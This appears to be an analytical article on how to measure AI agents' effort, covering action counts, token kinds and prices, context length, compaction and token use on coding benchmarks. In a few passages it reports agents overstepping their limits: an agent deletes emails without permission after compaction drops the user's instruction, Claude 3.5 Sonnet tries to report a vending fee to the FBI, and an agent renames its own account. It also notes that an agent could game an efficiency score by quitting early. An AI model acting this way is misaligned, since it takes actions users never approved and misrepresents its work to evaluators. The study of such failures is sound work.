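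A more likely explanation is that longer tasks give agents more chances to make a mistake they can't recover from. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that success dropped sharply as tasks required more tool calls. Going back one step rescued 5% of unsuccessful runs, and going back four steps rescued 24%.

Even in *AppSim-Bench*, success depended on more than a task's length. Most models succeeded on fewer than 15% of tasks that required applying a numerical cutoff, such as a maximum price, but did considerably better when they only had to compare numbers. A person's route through an app may not be the shortest, so these counts only approximate the minimum number of actions, which is one way to define required effort.

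Feng and colleagues also use the human counts to measure efficiency. Their Action Overhead metric is the number of actions an agent takes divided by the number of human steps, averaged over the tasks the agent completed. Claude Opus 4.7 took about twice as many actions as a person. GPT-5.4 had a lower ratio, 1.56, but completed only 29% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Opus. If an agent takes the most extra actions on the tasks it fails, leaving those tasks out makes it look more efficient than it is.

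### What an efficiency score can hide

*Odysseys* has no human step counts, so Jang and colleagues measure efficiency differently. Each task has a list of requirements, about six on average. If an agent meets a share $s_i$ of the requirements of task $i$ in $n_i$ steps, its trajectory efficiency over $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.12% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.06%, but Opus met every requirement on 44.5% of tasks, compared with only 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

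The score gives partial work too much credit if a user needs the whole task done. An agent that meets one of six requirements in 10 steps and then quits scores 1.67% on that task, while an agent that meets all six in 80 steps scores 1.25%. An agent could therefore raise its average score by quitting early on every task.

Tasks of different lengths also have different maximum scores. A perfect run scores 5% on a task that requires 20 steps and 1% on one that requires 100, so short tasks influence the average disproportionately. Jang and colleagues can't correct for this because they don't know the fewest steps each task requires.

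The biggest improvement in the study barely changed trajectory efficiency. All agents initially had a limit of 100 steps, which Opus reached on 39% of tasks. Raising the limit to 200 increased the share of tasks Opus completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%, but its trajectory efficiency only rose from 1.06% to 1.08%. Opus did useful work at about the same rate under both limits, but needed more than 100 steps to finish many tasks. The extra steps didn't help Qwen-3.5-9B, which completed one of 76 hard tasks with either limit.

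### Counting only changes outside the agent

One can also count only the actions that change something outside the agent. Sending a message, paying a bill or renaming an account counts, while reading and searching don't. By this count, the 98-action run in which the agent renamed its own account has two actions, and Wang and colleagues say those two changes "are what matter". Such changes are a good place to start when checking a run for damage.

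This count depends less on tool size. An agent that corrects the date in 300 files changes 300 files, whether it makes 300 edits or runs one script. But the count is a poor measure of effort, because many tasks require no outside changes. For the travel-budget job, it is zero with all three sets of tools. Some tasks in *AppSim-Bench* ask only for an answer, such as a price, and an agent can take 50 steps and fail to find it without changing anything that matters.

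Changes also vary in size, yet correcting a typo and deleting a customer database each count as one. Whoever counts the changes has to decide whether to include unsent drafts and files in the agent's own workspace.

Agents' logs may not be complete enough for this count. Wang and colleagues warn that if a harness restores an agent to an earlier state after an error, the agent can repeat an action it has already taken, such as a payment. Restoring the agent doesn't reverse the first payment, but its restored history may contain only the second, so one would have to check with the bank to count both.

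## Which tokens should be counted, and are they the same for every model?

A script that does the work of 25 tool calls counts as one call, but it uses more tokens than an ordinary call. Token counts can also include the model's reasoning, which counts of rounds and actions leave out. Providers charge by the token, so logs usually include token counts already. But "tokens used" can refer to several quantities, and in the invented bug fix the largest is 49 times the smallest. The amount of text and computation per token also differs between models.

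### Kinds of token and their prices

The input and output in an agent's run include:

- Fresh input, which the model is reading for the first time, such as the user's request or a file the agent has just opened.
- Cached input, which the model has read at an earlier call. The provider stores the results of processing this text (a cache write) and loads them at later calls (a cache read) instead of doing the work again.
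- Visible output, meaning replies and tool calls.
- Reasoning, which the model writes while working out what to do. Many providers hide it or show only a summary.

Tool results have no separate price. They count as fresh input when the model first receives them and as cached input in later calls, so a bill doesn't show how much of the input came from tools.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of coding agents, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's interface reports four separately priced kinds of token: non-cached input, cache writes, cache reads and output. In a 31-round run they followed in detail, the main cost was output in rounds where the agent planned or wrote a test script, and fresh input in rounds where it read files or ran tests.

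Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output, even if the user can't read them. The delay before the answer starts gives some idea of how many there are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that this OpenAI model takes about three seconds to start its answer at its lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at its highest.

The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, and two Artificial Analysis reviews, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and a July 2026 review of Claude Opus 5.

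| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cache read | Output | Output price ÷ cache-read price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $0.15 | $9 | 60 |

An output token costs as much as 50 cache-read tokens on one model and 200 on another, so no single set of weights can combine the different kinds of tokens into one count that works for every model.

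Providers also charge differently for storing cached tokens. For Opus 5, a cache write costs $6.25 per million tokens, 25% more than fresh input, and the tokens stay cached for five minutes. For the older Gemini 3 Pro, Google charged $4.50 per million cached tokens per hour, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

### Why input grows faster than the number of rounds

Because the harness resends the whole history at every call, the model reads the first prompt $n$ times in a run of $n$ rounds. It reads the text added in the first round $n-1$ times, the text added in the second round $n-2$ times, and the text added in the last round not at all. If the first prompt has $s$ tokens and each round adds $a$, then

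$$\text{total input} = ns + a\big[(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1+0\big] = ns + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

In the invented bug fix, $s$ is 5,000 and $a$ is 2,000. Here is what happens if it takes twice as many rounds:

| | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 times |
| Largest context | 43,000 | 83,000 | 1.9 times |
| Total input | 480,000 | 1,760,000 | 3.7 times |

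This growth is quadratic, so doubling the rounds in a long run roughly quadruples the input. Some papers call it exponential. Bai and colleagues, for example, attribute the high token use of coding agents to "the exponential growth of input tokens". A forecast that assumed exponential growth would multiply the input by 3.7 again for every further 20 rounds and reach about 87 million tokens at 100 rounds, while the formula gives 10.4 million.

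The formula assumes that every round adds the same amount and that the harness never shortens the history, for example by compaction. In real runs, the total also depends on when large pieces of text arrive. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file in round 2 of 20, the file adds 180,000 tokens to the total input, because the model reads it again in each of the 18 later calls. If the agent opens the same file in round 19, it adds only 10,000.

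Grouping tool calls also makes a big difference to the total input. If the agent fixes the bug in 10 rounds that each add 4,000 tokens, the total falls from 480,000 to 230,000 tokens, even though the tools return the same text and the model writes the same amount.

The total also depends on whether the model's reasoning stays in the history. Suppose the model writes another 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of the 20 rounds, which raises its output from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. The input stays at 480,000 tokens if the harness drops the reasoning after each call, but rises to 670,000 if the reasoning remains in the history, as it can with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

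A model's context limit does little to restrict the total number of tokens an agent processes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the input, an agent could run for 459 rounds and process more than 212 million input tokens before reaching that limit.

### What the bug fix costs

Caching makes most of this rereading cheap. At the prices for Claude Opus 5, if the provider stores all new text and every call finds the earlier text in the cache, the 20-round bug fix costs 74 cents:

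| Kind | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 43,000 | $6.25 | $0.27 |
| Cache reads | 437,000 | $0.50 | $0.22 |
| Output | 10,000 | $25.00 | $0.25 |

The three costs are nearly equal, although there are almost 44 times as many cache reads as output tokens. Without caching, the run would cost $2.65.

With 40 rounds, the cost rises to $1.86, which is 2.5 times as much, while the input grows to 3.7 times as much. Only the cache reads grow quadratically, so they make up more of the bill as the run gets longer. They were the largest part of the bill in Bai and colleagues' coding runs.

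A delay can also raise the cost without changing the token count. If the tests just before the last call take six minutes and the cache expires, the provider has to process and store 41,000 old tokens again, which adds about 24 cents, or a third of the original cost.

### Three runs, three rankings

Two more invented runs show how much the choice of count can matter. Both start with a 5,000-token prompt. In the first, an agent writes a long report in five rounds, each of which adds 8,000 tokens of writing and 500 from tools. In the second, an agent opens a document of about 200,000 tokens and answers a question about it, which takes two rounds and 500 tokens of output.

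| | Bug fix | Long report | Long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | **40,000** | 500 |
| Tokens processed | **490,000** | 150,000 | 210,500 |
| Largest context | 43,000 | 39,000 | **205,000** |
| Cost at Opus 5 prices, with caching | $0.74 | $1.28 | **$1.30** |

Each run has the highest total on one of the three token counts. The bug fix processes more tokens than the other two combined but costs the least, because most of its tokens are cheap cache reads.

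This makes a total difficult to interpret on its own. The 23-hour Claude Code turn mentioned earlier used 3.57 billion tokens, but without a breakdown by kind of token, it is hard to tell how much the agents wrote or how much new text they read.

### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers commonly build one by starting with single bytes or characters, then repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare names, long numbers and random file identifiers remain in several pieces.

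Developers build tokenizers from different collections of text and choose different vocabulary sizes, so two models can split the same error message into different numbers of tokens. If the collection was mostly English, a Burmese sentence will usually break into more tokens than its English translation, so an agent working on Burmese documents can have a higher token count than one doing the same job in English.

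Tokenizers can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, so comparing token counts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mixes a change in the model's behaviour with a change in how text is split into tokens.

Suppose a new tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text. In the bug fix, $s$ rises to 6,000 and $a$ to 2,400, and the total input also rises by 20%, from 480,000 to 576,000. The increase stays at 20% however long the run is, because the formula is linear in $s$ and $a$. The user pays 20% more for the same work if the price per token stays the same, and about 17% less text fits within a fixed context limit.

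One could recount everything with a single reference tokenizer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* mentions doing this only in the rare cases where a provider reports no count. Otherwise Artificial Analysis uses the provider's own numbers, which makes sense for calculating costs because customers pay for those tokens. A common tokenizer would be better for comparing amounts of text, but nobody outside the provider can recount reasoning that the provider hides.

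Counting characters or bytes instead avoids the tokenizer but has its own problems. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one.

### A token is not a fixed amount of computation

Even if two models split text identically, they may do very different amounts of arithmetic for each token. As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (a number learned in training) that the model uses.

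Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, as Latent Space reported in February. That comes to about 34 billion operations per token. Artificial Analysis lists a later version as "Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B", meaning 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. That version needs about 190 billion operations per token, 5.6 times as many. Two runs with equal token counts, one on each model, could therefore differ more than fivefold in computation.

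The context adds to this. Through a mechanism known as attention, a model relates each new token to the tokens before it, which takes more work when there are more of them. A rough formula for the computation per token is

$$C \approx 2P + bL,$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $L$ is the context length, and $b$ depends on the model's design. In a short context the first term dominates, while in a very long one the second can matter a great deal. Some developers change the design to reduce it. The developers of GLM-5, for example, adopted a sparse form of attention to save computation on long contexts, according to Latent Space.

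Prices sometimes also depend on context length. Gemini 3 Pro's price per million tokens rose from $2 to $4 for input and from $12 to $18 for output when the context exceeded 200,000 tokens.

The kind of token also matters. A cache read skips most of the work of processing old text, though new tokens still have to attend to it. In the bug fix, 437,000 of the 480,000 input tokens were cache reads. Output takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as fresh input, but a model can process many input tokens at once and normally has to generate output one token at a time. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason output costs more.

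Providers can also do work that the user never sees. Suppose a provider has a model write eight answers of 10,000 tokens each in parallel and returns the best one. If the provider reports only that answer's tokens, the log shows 10,000 output tokens when the model wrote 80,000, and the user can't detect this from the count.

Prices don't establish whether tokens are the same for every model, because providers can charge different amounts for the same token. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders also can't reliably convert GPT-6 Astra's tokens into computing operations, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

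### How far models differ on the same tests

Artificial Analysis publishes token counts for its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. These range from 3,000 factual questions to 91 office tasks on which an agent may take up to 500 turns. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and its *GPT-6 Astra* release page give these results for the two models at their highest effort settings:

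| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 65 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Output tokens | 275 million | 54.3 million | 5.1 |
| Input tokens | 28.3 billion | 1.68 billion | 16.8 |
| Cost per task | $26.54 | $6.24 | 4.3 |

Fable spent about four, five or 17 times as much effort as Astra, depending on the unit. Fable's output was less than 1% of its input, so a count of all tokens processed would consist almost entirely of input.

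Tokenizers are very unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference in input, but a difference in the number of rounds could. If two agents add the same amount of text per round, one that takes four times as many rounds reads about 16 times as much. In September, Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap of this kind on GDPval-AA, another set of office tasks, where Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra took 24. The gap in cost is much smaller than the gap in input, partly because a cache read costs a fifth as much on Fable 5.2 as on Astra.

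The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra at each of its five settings:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

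Astra writes 5.3 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, slightly more than the ratio between Fable 5.2 and Astra. A comparison that doesn't mention the setting is therefore close to useless. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 110 million output tokens for that model at the extra-high setting. The 275 million tokens for version 5.2 are for the max setting, so the two figures don't show that version 5.2 writes 2.5 times as much.

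Older counts show large changes within one model family. In February 2026, Latent Space reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 74 million tokens on the index, up from 25 million for Sonnet 4.5, and that its score rose from 43 to 51. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) then found that Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns. Sonnet 5's input probably grew by much more than 40%, because each extra turn adds rereading.

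But newer models don't always write more. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score with 27,000 output tokens per task, against Fable's 78,000. On Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but each task cost about 15% more. Every kind of token costs 2.5 times as much on Astra, so with the same mix of kinds, each task would have cost about 17% less. Presumably a larger share of Astra's tokens were of the expensive kinds.

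The February counts aren't comparable with the current ones, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index several times. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on 1 September, 53 eight days later, and 49 on version 5.0 of the index. The model hadn't become worse; the tests had changed, so neither scores nor token counts can be compared across versions.

A token count for one model can include another model's tokens. Artificial Analysis runs Fable with a fallback that sends requests flagged for safety to a Claude Opus model. In the pre-release test of Fable 5.1, the Opus model wrote about 4% of the output.

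### What each count is good for

Output tokens, including reasoning tokens, are useful for estimating how long a model will take to write its output. Claude Fable 5.2 generates about 103 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens take a little over a minute and a half, not counting the time for tools and for reading input. Output tokens are also a reasonable way to compare effort settings of the same model, because the tokenizer stays the same.

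Calculating the bill for a run requires separate counts of the four priced kinds of token and the prices on the day of the run. The number of tokens processed can't replace those counts, but it is useful for finding wasteful habits. If two runs of the same model end with similar contexts but one processed twice as many tokens, the agent in that run probably worked in smaller steps.

To measure how much material an agent took in, it is better to count each piece of text once. The bug fix has 43,000 tokens of distinct input when done in 20 rounds and 41,000 when done in 10, although the total input differs by a factor of two. Cache writes in a log approximate the distinct input if the harness caches all new text and the cache doesn't expire. The count still includes files the agent didn't need to open and any of its own output that went back into its prompt.

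## Is context length a measure of difficulty?

Context length is the number of tokens a model receives in one call. Models tend to make more mistakes as it grows, but whether a task with a long context is hard depends partly on what "context length" means, because people use the term for four different quantities.

### Four lengths

- The context window is the most text a model accepts in one call. It describes the model, whatever the task.
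- The size of the material is how much text someone has to read to do the task.
- The largest context is the longest the context gets during a run, which depends on what the agent opens and how the harness trims the history.
- Tokens processed is the total over all calls.

If GPT-6 Astra does the invented bug fix, the four lengths might be 922,000, 12,000, 43,000 and 490,000 tokens, in that order. The 12,000 tokens would be the failing test and the relevant code.

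The amount of material an agent would need to read is the best candidate for a measure of difficulty, since it doesn't depend on how the agent works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured it by running scripted tool calls that fetch all of this material, then counting the tokens in the results.

### Why extra text can make a question harder

When a model processes a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Relevant text therefore competes with everything else. In a much simplified picture, one relevant token scores $m$ higher than each of $n$ irrelevant ones, and its weight is

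$$w = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n}.$$

If $e^m$ is 10,000, the relevant token gets 91% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 1% among a million. Real models combine many attention mechanisms over many layers, so the formula can't predict their accuracy.

Decoys can make even a short text difficult. If nine decoys score as highly as the relevant token, that token's attention weight can't exceed 10%.

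### What tests of long input have found

The first popular test hid a "needle", a short piece of information, in a long unrelated text and asked the model to find it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes later, more demanding tests. RULER (2024) could be set to any length and included tasks that required the whole text, such as counting frequent words. NoLiMa (2025) made it harder to find the needle just by matching words. Other early work found that models retrieved facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near either end.

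Newer models still lose accuracy on long inputs, but some lose much more than others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points, while GLM-4.7 lost 24.3, falling from 30.1 to 5.8.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) varied the length of the input separately from the amount of reasoning. It gave models descriptions of scientific papers and their references, mixed with other text such as Wikipedia passages or code. A typical question was whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another.

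Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60% as inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of ten points. Chain length had a clearer effect. With inputs of 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored at least 83% on chains of up to 16 papers and 59% on chains of 32.

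An even smaller change to the task made a bigger difference. In a multiple-choice version, Tran and Saparov added one line to the input, an option saying that none of the listed papers was connected. This option was never correct, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose it on 85 of 100 questions, so its accuracy fell from 68% to 14%. It also wrote about half as many tokens, which suggests that it stopped searching earlier.

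### Same length, different difficulty

Jain and Velingker kept synthetic inputs at about 128,000 tokens and changed what the model had to find. One task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of random words. They made this harder by planting eight sequences with only one pair of words in the wrong order, or by using shorter words so that the same number of tokens held more candidates. In another task, asking for all matching sequences instead of any one greatly lowered most models' accuracy, even though there was only one match in both cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did much better.

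Shortening a text can make a task easier or impossible, depending on what is removed. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) cut inputs to a quarter of their length by removing either the middle, regardless of content, or only irrelevant text. On a test that hides simple facts in passages from books, removing the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92% to 31%, while removing irrelevant text raised it from 93% to 95%. Removing irrelevant text raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by ten points on the same test but lowered it by 11 on a test based on long conversations.

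The form of the text matters too. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total length. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which asks questions about 94 online discussions, the average accuracy of 18 models fell by only 0.07 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, and length explained little of the difference in accuracy between discussions.

### When the agent has to fetch the text itself

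*LOCA-bench* shows much larger drops. It has 15 tasks adapted from Toolathlon, in versions with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material. In one task, the agent collects exam details from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

| Success rate | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
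| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Zeng and colleagues keep the instructions the same at every size, but a version with more courses can also have more exams to enter, and a single mistake fails the attempt. If an agent enters each exam correctly 98% of the time, it gets all of them right 90% of the time with five exams and 36% of the time with 50. Part of the drop could therefore occur even if long contexts did no harm. At 256,000 tokens, the material also exceeds the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5.

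Agents didn't read in proportion to the material, either. Beyond 96,000 tokens, tool calls mostly stopped increasing. One agent fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products in a shop, found no match and stopped. When an agent quits early, the largest context, like the number of rounds, can therefore make a task look smaller than it is.

Here too, with 128,000 tokens of material, calling tools from code cut the text that passed through GPT-5.2's context from 141,000 tokens to 102,000, and the success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3%.

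Sometimes one tool call returns far too much text, such as the full source of a web page or every row in a database. In Toolathlon, this happened in about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Li and colleagues found that most models succeeded less often in these runs, though a few did about as well as usual. The tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices. The harness cut each result at 100,000 characters and let the agent page through the rest, so the outputs couldn't simply fill the context window. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length, because an agent that asks for a whole database when it needs one row may also be making other mistakes.

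### Vending-Bench: millions of tokens, simple decisions

A run can be very long without having a long context. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but each call to the model includes only the most recent 30,000.

Each decision is simple, yet every model had runs that went wrong, usually because of a small misunderstanding. The agent would assume an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, try to stock the machine and get an error. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

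Backlund and Petersson found almost no relation between the day an agent's context filled up and the day it stopped selling (a correlation of 0.167 across nine models). If the growing context made agents stop, the two days should tend to be close together. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Nine averages from early-2025 models are weak evidence, but GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of the history.

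A more likely explanation, also given for long phone-app tasks, is that each extra decision is another chance to make a mistake from which the agent rarely recovers. If so, the number of decisions matters more than the context length. The sequel also makes individual decisions harder. It adds adversarial suppliers and covers a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

### How compaction breaks the link with effort

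Vending-Bench simply drops the oldest text. Most current agents use compaction instead, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe in detail. It typically works like this:

1. The harness tracks the context length and pauses the task when it passes a threshold, for example 95% of the window.
2. It sends the history to a model with instructions to summarise it.
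3. It replaces the history with the summary. It may keep the full record in storage, but the model no longer sees it.
4. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with everything since.

Suppose the bug fix turns into a much bigger job. As before, the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. Each time the prompt reaches 105,000 tokens, the harness compacts the history into a 10,000-token summary.

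| | 50 rounds | 500 rounds with compaction | 500 rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest context | 103,000 | 105,000 | 1,003,000 |
| Total input | 2.7 million | 30.3 million | 252 million |

With compaction, the longer run has 10 times as many rounds and 11 times as much input, but its largest context is only 2% bigger. Once compaction has begun, the largest context depends mostly on the threshold the developer set.

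In *LOCA-bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 130,000 tokens, but with compaction 1,476,000 tokens of text passed through its context, counting removed text once, compared with 191,000 without compaction. The extra text made little difference to the success rate, which rose from 10.7% to 13.3%, or two more successes in 75 attempts. GPT-5.2 took in less text with compaction than without it, and its success rate also changed by only two attempts.

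### What gets lost in a summary

Compaction shortens the context but can make the rest of the task harder. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything.

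In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so restoring a missing instruction doesn't always prevent them.

In a larger experiment, the researchers inserted instructions of this kind into long chats, tool-use sessions and research runs. On average, 17% of the instructions survived compaction. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing, and most of the other methods used fairly small models. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summarising prompt.

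More instructions survived summarization when the history was shorter, when they came near the end, or when the user repeated them. The best remedy was to keep lasting instructions in a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. A small model made the list by reading only the user's messages and copying the instructions from them, and more than 90% then survived.

### How small can a summary be?

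Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a game in which Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question, which he has to answer from the message alone. The researchers proved that the shortest summary that keeps an agent's error rate below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below the same level.

The necessary length therefore depends on what someone might ask later. If the only later question is whether the tests passed, one bit is enough, even after a million tokens of work. If the question could be about any item in a long list, the summary has to preserve information about every item. For a list of $N$ arbitrary items, a summary that never misses a listed item and wrongly accepts an unlisted one with probability at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

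$$N \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits in the worst case. With 15,000 items and a 1% rate of false acceptances, that is about 100,000 bits.

One test of compaction used a list of 15,000 web addresses, which took up about 500,000 tokens. Anthropic's compaction service, using Claude Opus 4.8, was told in advance that the only questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Its summaries were about 14,000 bits long and described the list in general terms, for instance as containing many phishing sites. The model then got 51% to 56% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The test covers one service and an unusually demanding kind of list, so it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary agent work.

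Opus 4.8 got only 2% wrong with the whole list in context. Half a million tokens were easy to handle when each answer required finding just one line. The same questions became impossible after compaction, even though the context was far shorter.

### Where context length is useful

Context length can indicate difficulty within a single task if a tester adds irrelevant text and changes nothing else. Testers can't use it to rank different tasks by difficulty, because a short chain of reasoning in a long document may be easier than a long chain in a short one.

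The largest context helps identify runs that came close to the window limit, where the harness may have cut or summarised something important. It can't measure effort in a run with compaction. Evaluators comparing such runs should also record how many times the harness compacted the history and how much new text the agent took in, and keep the summaries so that others can check what was left out.

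## Do the tokens an agent spends show how hard the task was?

The number of tokens an agent spends shows only roughly how hard the task was. Agents tend to spend more tokens on tasks that take people longer, but the count also depends on the model, on chance and on when the agent gives up. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how close the connection is. Bai and colleagues found that experts' ratings of difficulty were a weak guide to the number of tokens coding agents used. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose steadily with the time the task takes a person.

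### 16,000 runs on 500 coding tasks

Bai and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects, each with the project's code and tests that check the fix. Eight models each attempted every task four times: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All ran in the OpenHands harness, which kept the whole history in the prompt without compacting it.

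The benchmark includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Only three tasks were in the longest category, so the researchers merged it with the one-to-four-hour category.

They compared these ratings with token use by means of Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orderings agree. Take any two tasks. If the one with the harder rating also used more tokens, the pair agrees, and if it used fewer, the pair disagrees. With $C$ agreeing pairs, $D$ disagreeing pairs and no ties,

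$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Without ties, tau is 1 if every pair agrees, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. The result was 0.32. If the three rating groups are of equal size, this means that about 70% of the pairs with different ratings agree, compared with 50% for guessing. The same tau without ties would mean 66%. The figures differ because three ratings for 500 tasks produce many ties, and the usual correction for ties keeps tau below 1 even when the order is perfect. With three equal groups, the highest possible value is 0.82.

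Tasks rated as longer tend to use more tokens, but there are many exceptions. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Of those rated over an hour, 11.1% used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

### How much the count varies by chance

Averaged over runs, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. When the same model ran the same task four times, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases.

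Total tokens in a long run grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds. An agent that uses twice as many tokens as another has therefore taken only about 1.4 times as many rounds, and one that uses 30 times as many tokens has taken about 5.5 times as many rounds.

Chance is probably not the main reason the ratings predict tokens so poorly. If token counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs corresponds to a typical deviation of about 40% for a single run. Averaging four runs, as Bai and colleagues did, cuts this to about 18%. The tasks that used the most tokens varied more from run to run than this assumes, but much of the overlap between ratings must come from the tasks themselves. An agent can consistently use far more tokens on one problem than on another, even when experts expect both to take an hour.

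### Do the more expensive runs succeed more often?

The answer depends on what one compares. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates with each of the models, as one would expect if hard tasks take more tokens and fail more often.

The researchers ranked each model's four runs on each task from cheapest to most expensive. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, the success rate fell back at the high end.

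A likely reason for the peak in the middle is that an agent may use few tokens because it found the fix or because it settled for a wrong one, and may use many because it is checking its work or because it is lost. In the runs that used more tokens, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, so many of them were probably lost. But the repetition could be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause, so stopping an agent from rereading files might not rescue the run.

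Models that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, with some large exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with few tokens. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate.

### Models keep their habits on easy and hard tasks alike

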